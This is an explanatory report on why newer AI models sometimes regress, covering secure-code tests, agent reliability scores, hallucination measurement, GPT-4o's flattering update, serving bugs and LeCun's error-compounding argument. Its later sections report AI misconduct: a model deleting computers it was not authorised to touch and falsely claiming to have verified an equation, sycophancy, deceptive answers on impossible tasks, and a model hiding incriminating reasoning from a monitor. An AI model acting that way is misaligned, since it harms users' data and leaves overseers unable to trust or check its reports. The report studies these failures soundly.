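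Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models got worse in their middle versions on one measure, the share of tasks on which 50 attempts produced a working program but no secure one. That share rose by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen (about nine of the 119 tasks), 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. Z.ai's newest version was clearly better than its first, while Qwen's and Moonshot's did not differ significantly from theirs. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that comparing only the first and last versions would miss the worse results in between.

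On single attempts, the same three middle versions were about as secure as before. To see how this can happen, suppose an old model writes secure code on 5% of its attempts at each of two tasks. In 50 attempts at either task, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one secure program. A new model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at one task and 0% at the other. Its average is still 5%, but it will never solve the second task securely, however many times it tries. The dip would therefore matter more to people who generate many programs and choose the best than to those who take the first answer.

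Part of Qwen's dip may come from comparing different kinds of model. Its middle version was a specialised coding model that did not reason before answering, unlike the versions before and after it. Even so, a customer who switched to it for its coding ability would have received less secure code on some tasks.

Some weaknesses also got worse even as models improved on average. On one kind of search task, older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. Their newest ones treat the search term as a regular expression, a pattern written in a small language for matching text. An attacker can then send a pattern and a text that keep the computer busy for a very long time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped making errors with integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made them more often than any of the other newest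 models. These details are less certain than the overall trend, because some weaknesses appeared in only one or two tasks.

Two weaknesses stayed near the maximum in almost every model. Log injection lets an attacker forge an entry in a program's records by hiding a line break in a message, and HTTP response splitting uses line breaks to alter what a web server sends. These weaknesses seem unlikely to reflect a fundamental limitation of the technology, although *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (Reiter, 2026) suggests that a failure shared by a whole set of older models may indicate one. Programmers can prevent both attacks by removing line breaks, and GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs. The newest OpenAI models then lost part of that gain.

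An earlier study by Alfonso Cannavale and colleagues found that newer models were "smarter, but not safer". Santos de Moura and colleagues agree that a gap remains between working code and secure code, but their results show that newer models are safer in absolute terms. Some of the improvement may come from models having seen the tasks in training, because the tasks were public before most of these models came out. Such exposure could not explain the weaknesses that persisted or returned.

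### Reliability has lagged behind capability

AI agents have improved less in consistency than in accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only slightly. The leading developers had similar scores, so the problem was not limited to one company.

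Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging three parts: consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes when a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions. For example, an agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when its tools fail gets 0.75 for that part of the test. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They keep safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

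Consistency lags partly because of how it is calculated. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistency of outcome on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. At p = 0.5 the score is 0, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.64. If an old model never completes a task and a new one completes it half the time, the new model is more useful, but the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.

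Rapid progress on hard tasks can therefore hold the reliability score down for a while, and the score may rise as agents master those tasks. Agents can fail less often than before while the score stays nearly flat, but a flat score does mean that users still have trouble knowing when to trust them. If an agent succeeds only half the time, someone has to check every result.

Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the lag may have changed since. Parikh's smaller experiment from September 2026 covers some later agents. In it, users gave coding agents instructions that the project's own documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction every time, while Anthropic's Claude Code never did so in six replies. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's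 own coding tool and in all six in another company's tool. With so few replies, the difference between the two Gemini results could be due to chance, but reliability also depends on the software around a model.

### Why the curve is hard to extend

Todd attributes progress to four methods that have kept working: training models on more text (pretraining), rewarding them for successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning), letting them reason for longer before answering (test-time compute) and building better software around them (agent scaffolding). None of these involves finding and repairing a particular fault. The arithmetic habit that disappeared within six weeks fits this account. Six weeks is very little time for a developer to read a paper, train a new model and release it, so the improvement was probably already under way.

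Developers can train a model to correct a particular weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest this approach for the two line-break attacks, since an existing method, SafeCoder, has made models write more secure code for the types of weakness in its training data. This is the closest equivalent to fixing a bug, but it still changes weights that the model uses for other work.

A curve fitted to past language models cannot estimate how many weaknesses remain, because language models lack the countable stock of separate faults that the Goel–Okumoto model assumes. Progress depends on how much computing power, data and research effort go into each new model, and on whether these keep producing gains. AI could therefore improve for longer than it would through fault-by-fault repair, or slow down for reasons unrelated to the number of weaknesses left. Leaving aside research done by AI itself,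 Lifland and Kokotajlo expect progress to slow as computing power and human research effort grow more slowly.

Capability trends also don't reliably predict any single behaviour, so Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks every time they change models.

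## When a new model is worse than the one before

A model can beat its predecessor on most benchmarks and still be worse at something its users care about. Hallucination is the best-documented case. In 2023 the heads of two AI companies predicted that it would soon stop being much of a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its newest models hallucinated two to three times as often as an older one on questions about people. Later models hallucinated less, though how much less depends on how each test counts errors.

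### Forecasts that hallucination would soon end

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*, Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast, then complained that by "largely eliminated" Suleyman meant a model that was still wrong 20% of the time.

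Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar date in Delhi the same month. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist using AI to invent South Asian recipes, asked him about hallucinated ingredients. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Altman's answer: "I think it will take us a year and a half, two years", which meant between December 2024 and June 2025. By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these". He also spoke of a balance between creativity and accuracy. Later that year, he told the business conference Dreamforce that much of the value of these systems is related to their hallucinating, as ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reported.

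Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She predicted that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining errors would probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them.

### The rise in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Like the earlier o1, they are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of publicly available facts about people, o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the models.

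OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because small models know fewer facts. o3's result was more surprising, because it also got more answers right than o1 (59% compared with 47%). OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, but added that the cause needed more research.

If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37 in every hundred unanswered and o3 left 8. o3 therefore answered 29 more per hundred, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

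Other tests suggest that the number of claims was only part of the problem. Two public benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact, measure errors as a share of the claims a model makes, so extra claims don't raise the rate unless they are less accurate. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong without web access, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). On LongFact's questions about people and places, the rates were 7.9% and 1.1%, according to figures from Nature quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. Either o3 went into more detail on subjects where its knowledge was weak, or its reasoning training had made it more prone to factual errors.

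Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had shared few details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. That caution was reasonable for a single private test, but the public benchmarks support the same conclusion as PersonQA.

### What happened in later models

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI compared it with earlier models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

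| | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims that were wrong | 4.5% | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 |

By these averages, o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per response and GPT-5 about 0.3. GPT-5 therefore made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per response but also 0.5 fewer correct ones, a trade most users would probably accept. A different language model graded the responses and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

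Whether Suleyman's forecast was right, according to this table, depends on what the 20% refers to. GPT-4o's error rate was already well below 20% as a share of claims, but just above it as a share of responses with a major error. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, o3 was still wrong 46% of the time without web access. Altman's forecast is easier to judge, because people were clearly still talking about hallucinations in June 2025.

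OpenAI tried to reduce one form of the problem by giving GPT-5 impossible tasks, such as ones that needed a broken tool, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. In a test that asked about images after OpenAI had removed them, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where GPT-5 was still wrong 40% of the time.

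Progress then slowed for a while. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors on typical ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI's product page, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 in a test at the highest reasoning effort with web search. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, made "substantially fewer" than Sol, with the largest gains at the fastest settings.

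The two comparisons from 2026 may be biased in favor of the newer model, because OpenAI took the test conversations from cases in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. For example, two models might each get 10% of questions wrong, with unrelated errors. If the old model repeats its mistakes, it will fail every question that its own users reported, while the new one will get about nine in ten of them right, even though the two are equally accurate overall. The bias is weaker if the reports mostly concerned still older models. OpenAI's tests also changed between 2025 and 2026, so no single series of figures runs from o1 to Astra.

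### How the choice of measure changes the trend

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers many developers' models. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know.

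This formula can rank models in the opposite order from a simple count of errors. The table applies it to two invented models, A and B, and to OpenAI's PersonQA results, assuming those results are shares of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 64 |
| Model B | 40 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 16 |
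| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30% | 31 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75% | −12 |

Model A makes fewer errors than Model B and knows twice as much, but its hallucination rate is twice as high. By the same formula, o4-mini has a slightly lower hallucination rate than o3, even though o4-mini gave 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. Very small models do reach low rates. In one earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

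The measure is still useful because it separates a model's tendency to guess from its knowledge. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of right answers and a net score of right answers minus wrong ones.

When Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark began in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%, and the next best models were at 48% (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By the time of GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate was 17% and the highest share of right answers was 57%. The current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the lowest rate, at 4%, which matches the 4.2% that Voss reported. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most right answers, at 79%.

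Fable's net score is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong and given no full answer to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, fourteen times Carbon's. The gap between their shares of wrong answers across all questions is less extreme but still large. Voss put Carbon among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it got at most about 2% of all the questions wrong. But Carbon's net score is no higher than 64, so it must have left about a third or more of the questions without a full answer. People may prefer Fable if they can easily check its answers, and Carbon otherwise.

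Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from its benchmark in October 2026, and most models' net scores then fell. A reader comparing scores from September and November could wrongly conclude that the models had got worse. Developers could train on the tenth of the original questions that the company has published, but when the new version came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

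Short questions are also easier than much professional work. HalluHard, a benchmark that Dongyang Fan and colleagues published in early 2026, tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Models must cite sources for their claims, and graders check whether each source exists and supports the claim. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, and errors became more frequent as conversations went on.

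Carbon's 4% and Opus 4.5's 30% measure different things. The 4% is a share of the short questions that the model failed to answer correctly, while the 30% concerns claims in long answers from a model released almost a year earlier. Newer models would presumably do better on HalluHard. But many of the errors on HalluHard are of the kind Bender predicted, where the cited document is real but does not contain what the model attributes to it. A reader who only checks that the source exists will miss them.

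### Why grading encourages guessing

In September 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues offered an explanation of why hallucinations arise and persist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates it with photographs of pets. A program can learn to label the animals as cats or dogs because they look different, but no program can learn to label them by birthday, because nothing in the picture reveals the date. Similarly, language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern.

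Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that always answers should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses "September 10" for every unknown birthday will score a point about once in 365 tries, while a model that abstains will never score. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

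On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer reasoning version of GPT-5 mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the older model higher, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

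p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, which AA-Omniscience uses to calculate its net score. At t = 0.75 it is 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. A model with 80% confidence should answer when the penalty is 3, for an expected gain of 0.2 points, and abstain when it is 9, because answering would have an expected loss of 1 point.

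How far o3 was a step backwards depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the formula, o1 and o3 earn the same total on PersonQA when a wrong answer loses about 0.71 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 41%. If the penalty is smaller, as it may be for someone brainstorming names to look up later, o3 is the better model. A journalist who will print the answer should be better served by o1, because a mistake there does far more harm.

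OpenAI has not confirmed that such scoring caused o3's errors. But in the GPT-5 system card, it warned that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

### Is hallucination a fault that developers can fix?

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience (TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*), while Gemini 4 Carbon, from the next generation, has a rate of 4%. The two models differ in size and were tested on somewhat different questions, but a drop this large is hard to explain by greater knowledge alone. Google must have made its models much more likely to abstain.

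This may even be easier for a small model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

That judgement is the remedy's weak point, because the penalty only works if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time will answer when the penalty is 9, and lose an average of 3 points each time. Many of the errors on HalluHard seem to be of this type, since a model that misreads a document has no obvious reason to be unsure. Abstention also leaves the user without an answer. GPT-5 mini declined to answer more than half of SimpleQA's questions, and a company that sells a chatbot may worry that customers will prefer a competitor's confident guesses.

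A mathematical version of the contrary view comes from Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, who proved in 2024 that any language model must give an output that differs from the correct one on some questions. They count an abstention as a hallucination if the question has a correct answer, so their theorem does not contradict OpenAI's claim. The theorem also does not set a rate, so hallucinations could still be very rare, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* argues. Bender argues more broadly that a language model only ever produces likely strings of words, so it is right only by chance. That is hard to reconcile with models that now decline selectively. If Carbon abstained as often on questions it could answer as on the rest, it would give far more wrong answers than it does.

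Developers can therefore correct most of the guessing, and have done so. They can reduce a model's ignorance but not eliminate it, and confident misreading has been harder to correct than either. However, if a developer trains its next model mainly on tasks that give no credit for abstaining, the guessing may return, as it seems to have done between o1 and o3.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Problems other than hallucination have also got worse from one version to the next. The 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou became famous largely for a test in which they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

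All 500 numbers were prime, so a program would have scored 100% by always replying "prime" and zero by always replying "not prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The model's default guess had changed, and a test using only primes couldn't distinguish this from a loss of mathematical ability.

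The objection explains most of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a program would score by always giving the same answer. They attributed part of this fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, improved over the same months. On programming tasks, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could have deleted the marks in seconds, but they would have caused failures at a company whose software ran the answers automatically.

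OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed. Zou suspected interference, where tuning a model for some tasks has unintended effects on others. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights for all of them. OpenAI never reversed the change, but it kept the March version available to developers into 2024, so those who depended on the old behaviour had time to adapt.

More recent system cards show similar ups and downs. OpenAI tests its models in long simulated conversations about mental health, in which a simulated user tries to draw out a harmful reply. GPT-5.4 gave acceptable responses 98.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 82.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. In the same kind of test on self-harm, the three models scored 97.7%, 86.8% and 85.6%, so Sol recovered on mental health but not on self-harm. GPT-6 Astra then improved on Sol in both. OpenAI chooses these conversations for their difficulty,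 and the scores are much lower than in ordinary use. The cause of GPT-5.5's dip is not public, so interference is only one possibility.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. The following week, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People tend to approve of agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

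Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard benchmarks looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy, so it released the model. After a weekend of complaints, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

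This regression could have compounded from release to release. Users reward flattery, the developer trains on their ratings, and the next version flatters them more and gets even higher ratings. Public ridicule stopped the loop, which the thumbs-up data alone would not have done because they were part of it.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, the last version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Other developers' models may not have improved in the same way. Praise that follows the user's preference is one of the three effects that Queen and Zou found had strengthened.

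### Persistence that went too far

GPT-5.6 Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at most things when OpenAI released it in July 2026, but it was also more likely to do things its user had not asked for. OpenAI's system card describes a case inside the company in which a user authorised Sol to delete three remote computers, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

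OpenAI suspects that the cause was partly Sol's greater persistence, which lets an agent finish long tasks. OpenAI had instructed earlier models to be careful not to overwrite users' data. For GPT-5.6, it tried to replace those instructions with training, while giving the model more autonomy. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The two models tied on a stricter measure that also required finishing the task.

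Eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra reversed much of this. In simulated office work without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol caused some unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, the overall rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI also replayed internal coding work and found that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

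The drop in flags is weaker evidence than the office tests. OpenAI's monitor looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and the company found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some misbehaviour may have become harder to see. The office tests count outcomes such as transactions, which don't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. Astra was safer than Sol in those tests, but it was worse in one respect, because its reasoning was harder to monitor.

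### Bugs in the systems that run Claude

A model can also seem to get worse while its weights stay the same. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse, and some suspected the company of saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. In September Anthropic denied this and described three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. Fewer than 1% of requests were affected at first, but a routine change to the way it distributed traffic on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server.
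- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might suddenly contain a Thai or Chinese character, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error.
- In the same week, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each token from the model's list of likely ones. The rewrite exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

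The compiler bug resembles the failed repairs Brooks described. Anthropic had noticed a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding.

These were ordinary software faults, which engineers could repair once they had found them. Finding them was harder, because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could examine. Its tests also did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This helps users, since it lowers m, but it also makes a fault harder to notice.

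Anthropic published a second account in April 2026, after complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent. This time two of the three causes were deliberate choices. In March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, a trade-off it later called wrong. In April it had told the agent to write more briefly, which harmed the quality of its code. The third was a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was meant to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repeat itself.

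### Causes and repair times

| Regression | Likely cause | What ended it | Time from release to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers about primes, 2023 | Interference in shared weights | No direct reversal; developers could keep the old version for a time | None |
| More guessing in o3, 2025 | Training that rewarded answers over abstentions | New training, in GPT-5 | 16 weeks |
| Flattery in GPT-4o, 2025 | A new reward based on users' ratings | Return to the previous version | 4 days |
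| Worse answers from Claude, 2025 | Three software bugs | Corrected code and settings | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Worse work from Claude Code, 2026 | Two product decisions and a bug | Reversal of the decisions and a corrected bug | 4 days to 5 weeks |
| Overreach in GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Training for persistence | New training, in GPT-6 Astra | 8 weeks |

None of these regressions is known to have grown from version to version until the developer lost control of it. But companies mostly write about problems they have already found and resolved, so a slow decline that nobody noticed would be missing from the table.

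How quickly a fault was fixed did not depend only on its cause. Software bugs are the easiest of these faults to repair, yet Anthropic's lasted longer than OpenAI's flattery problem, which came from training. OpenAI could restore the previous version without understanding exactly what had gone wrong. It also learned of the problem within days, because the flattery was obvious to almost anyone who used the model. Claude's bugs affected a minority of answers at any one time, and a user who got a bad answer could not tell whether the cause was a bug, a poor prompt or bad luck.

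Restoring an old version is less attractive when the new one is much better at other things. Withdrawing o3 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken away abilities that customers had begun to rely on, so OpenAI kept selling both and corrected the weakness in the next model. Until then, customers had to accept the regression or go back to an older model.

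## The argument that errors multiply over a long output

GPT-4o's flattery and o3's extra guessing appeared when OpenAI replaced one model with another. Errors can also build up within a single answer, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this makes language models unreliable over long outputs. His arithmetic is correct, but whether it describes real models depends mainly on how often they correct their own mistakes.

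### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictures all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a small part of the tree. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on one slide. It has three premises:

- Each token has some probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers.
- These errors are independent, so an earlier error makes a later one neither more nor less likely.
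- A model that has left the set of correct answers can't return to it, just as a branch of a tree never rejoins another.

An answer of n tokens is then correct only if the model avoids an error n times in a row:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 10-token answer is correct 90% of the time and a 100-token answer 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, about one answer in 23,000 is correct. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

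The Harvard slide did not mention that errors were assumed to be independent. LeCun called this "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and a later version of the slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors" (LeCun, 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*).

In this formula, one error doesn't make the next more likely, so errors don't compound. A longer answer is more likely to include an error only because it has more chances for one, just as rolling a fair die more times makes it more likely that a six will come up at least once.

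*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that a next-token predictor with enough capacity can in principle represent any distribution of texts, so writing one token at a time doesn't cause the problem by itself, either. The worry is that a real model will always have a small chance of error at each step.

### How large e is

LeCun's slides give no value for e, and the 1% is only an illustration. The formula implies that half of all answers are still correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, so halving e doubles that length. The length is about 69 tokens when e is 1% and 69,000 when e is 0.001%.

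Rapid progress is therefore compatible with the formula. The time horizon of AI agents doubled eight times between 2024 and April 2026, which would require e to fall to about 1/256 of its earlier value. In a 2023 thread on X, reposted on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that the models are "doomed", because a customer who needs 5,000 correct tokens has little reason to care that the model would fail at five million.

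e is also smaller than it may look, because many wordings are correct. An answer about the capital of France can begin with "Paris", "The capital" or "It's". LeCun's definition already allows for this, since it counts only tokens that leave the set of correct answers. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, who largely sides with LeCun, makes the same allowance. In Majumdar's account, paraphrases and synonyms do no harm, and trouble starts when the text commits the model to a meaning that rules out the right answer.

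Most tokens carry very little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, from the rest, which grammar and context nearly determine. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If k of the n tokens are key, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

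where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others.

Concentrating the errors in key tokens helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose a 100-token answer contains one error on average. If all the risk falls on nine key tokens, each has an 11% chance of error, and the whole answer is correct 35% of the time, slightly less than the 37% for evenly spread risk. The table assumes ten key tokens in the first 100, a 5% error rate on each and no risk elsewhere, so a 100-token answer is correct 60% of the time.

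| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 0.6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 20 | 36% |
| Not at all | 10 | 60% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow slowly because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Their evidence doesn't establish this. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text, as in the top row. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Slow growth seems plausible for a long text that carries out a single plan, but less so for a list of 200 legal citations, because each citation is another opportunity for error.

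### Whether one error leads to another

Errors in real outputs are not independent. Once a model has set up an equation correctly, fewer steps remain where it can go wrong. If it misreads the question, it may write several pages that are consistent with the misreading.

The blog post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a better argument for real compounding, made by a commenter called Razied who was defending LeCun. A language model learns from text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. In a chess commentary, ChatGPT might write that White has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books almost never contain this mistake, so the model has had little training on what should follow. It treats the capture as real, its next moves make even less sense, and the text becomes even less like what it was trained on.

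*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this effect and found more errors in generated text than the average error per step would predict. It also found that perplexity, a standard score for language models, follows the average error per step almost perfectly. Perplexity therefore doesn't reveal the extra errors that build up when a model continues its own text.

Clustering of this kind concentrates the errors in fewer answers. Suppose again that a model makes one error per 100 tokens on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-token answers have none. If each error causes others, so that they come in bursts of five (an amplification factor m of 0.8), there is one burst per 500 tokens on average, and about 82% of answers have no errors. For the same average error rate, compounding therefore leaves more answers without errors but makes the bad ones much worse, so a user may see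 many good answers in a row and then a very bad one.

### What repair does to the formula

The most important premise is that a model can't recover from an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats this as the main structural weakness of these models, since a model cannot take back a token once it has written it. But a model can write that an earlier token was wrong. In the comments on the blog post, one critic called LeCun "trivially wrong" because models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. In those cases the chance of error rises and then falls, which the formula does not allow.

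In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) tested whether a small Llama model would recover from an error by giving it a sentence that began "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued, "Wait, no that's not true", and named Facebook. On other attempts it went along with the false statement. That is reasonable for a model that also has to write fiction, but it means recovery isn't guaranteed.

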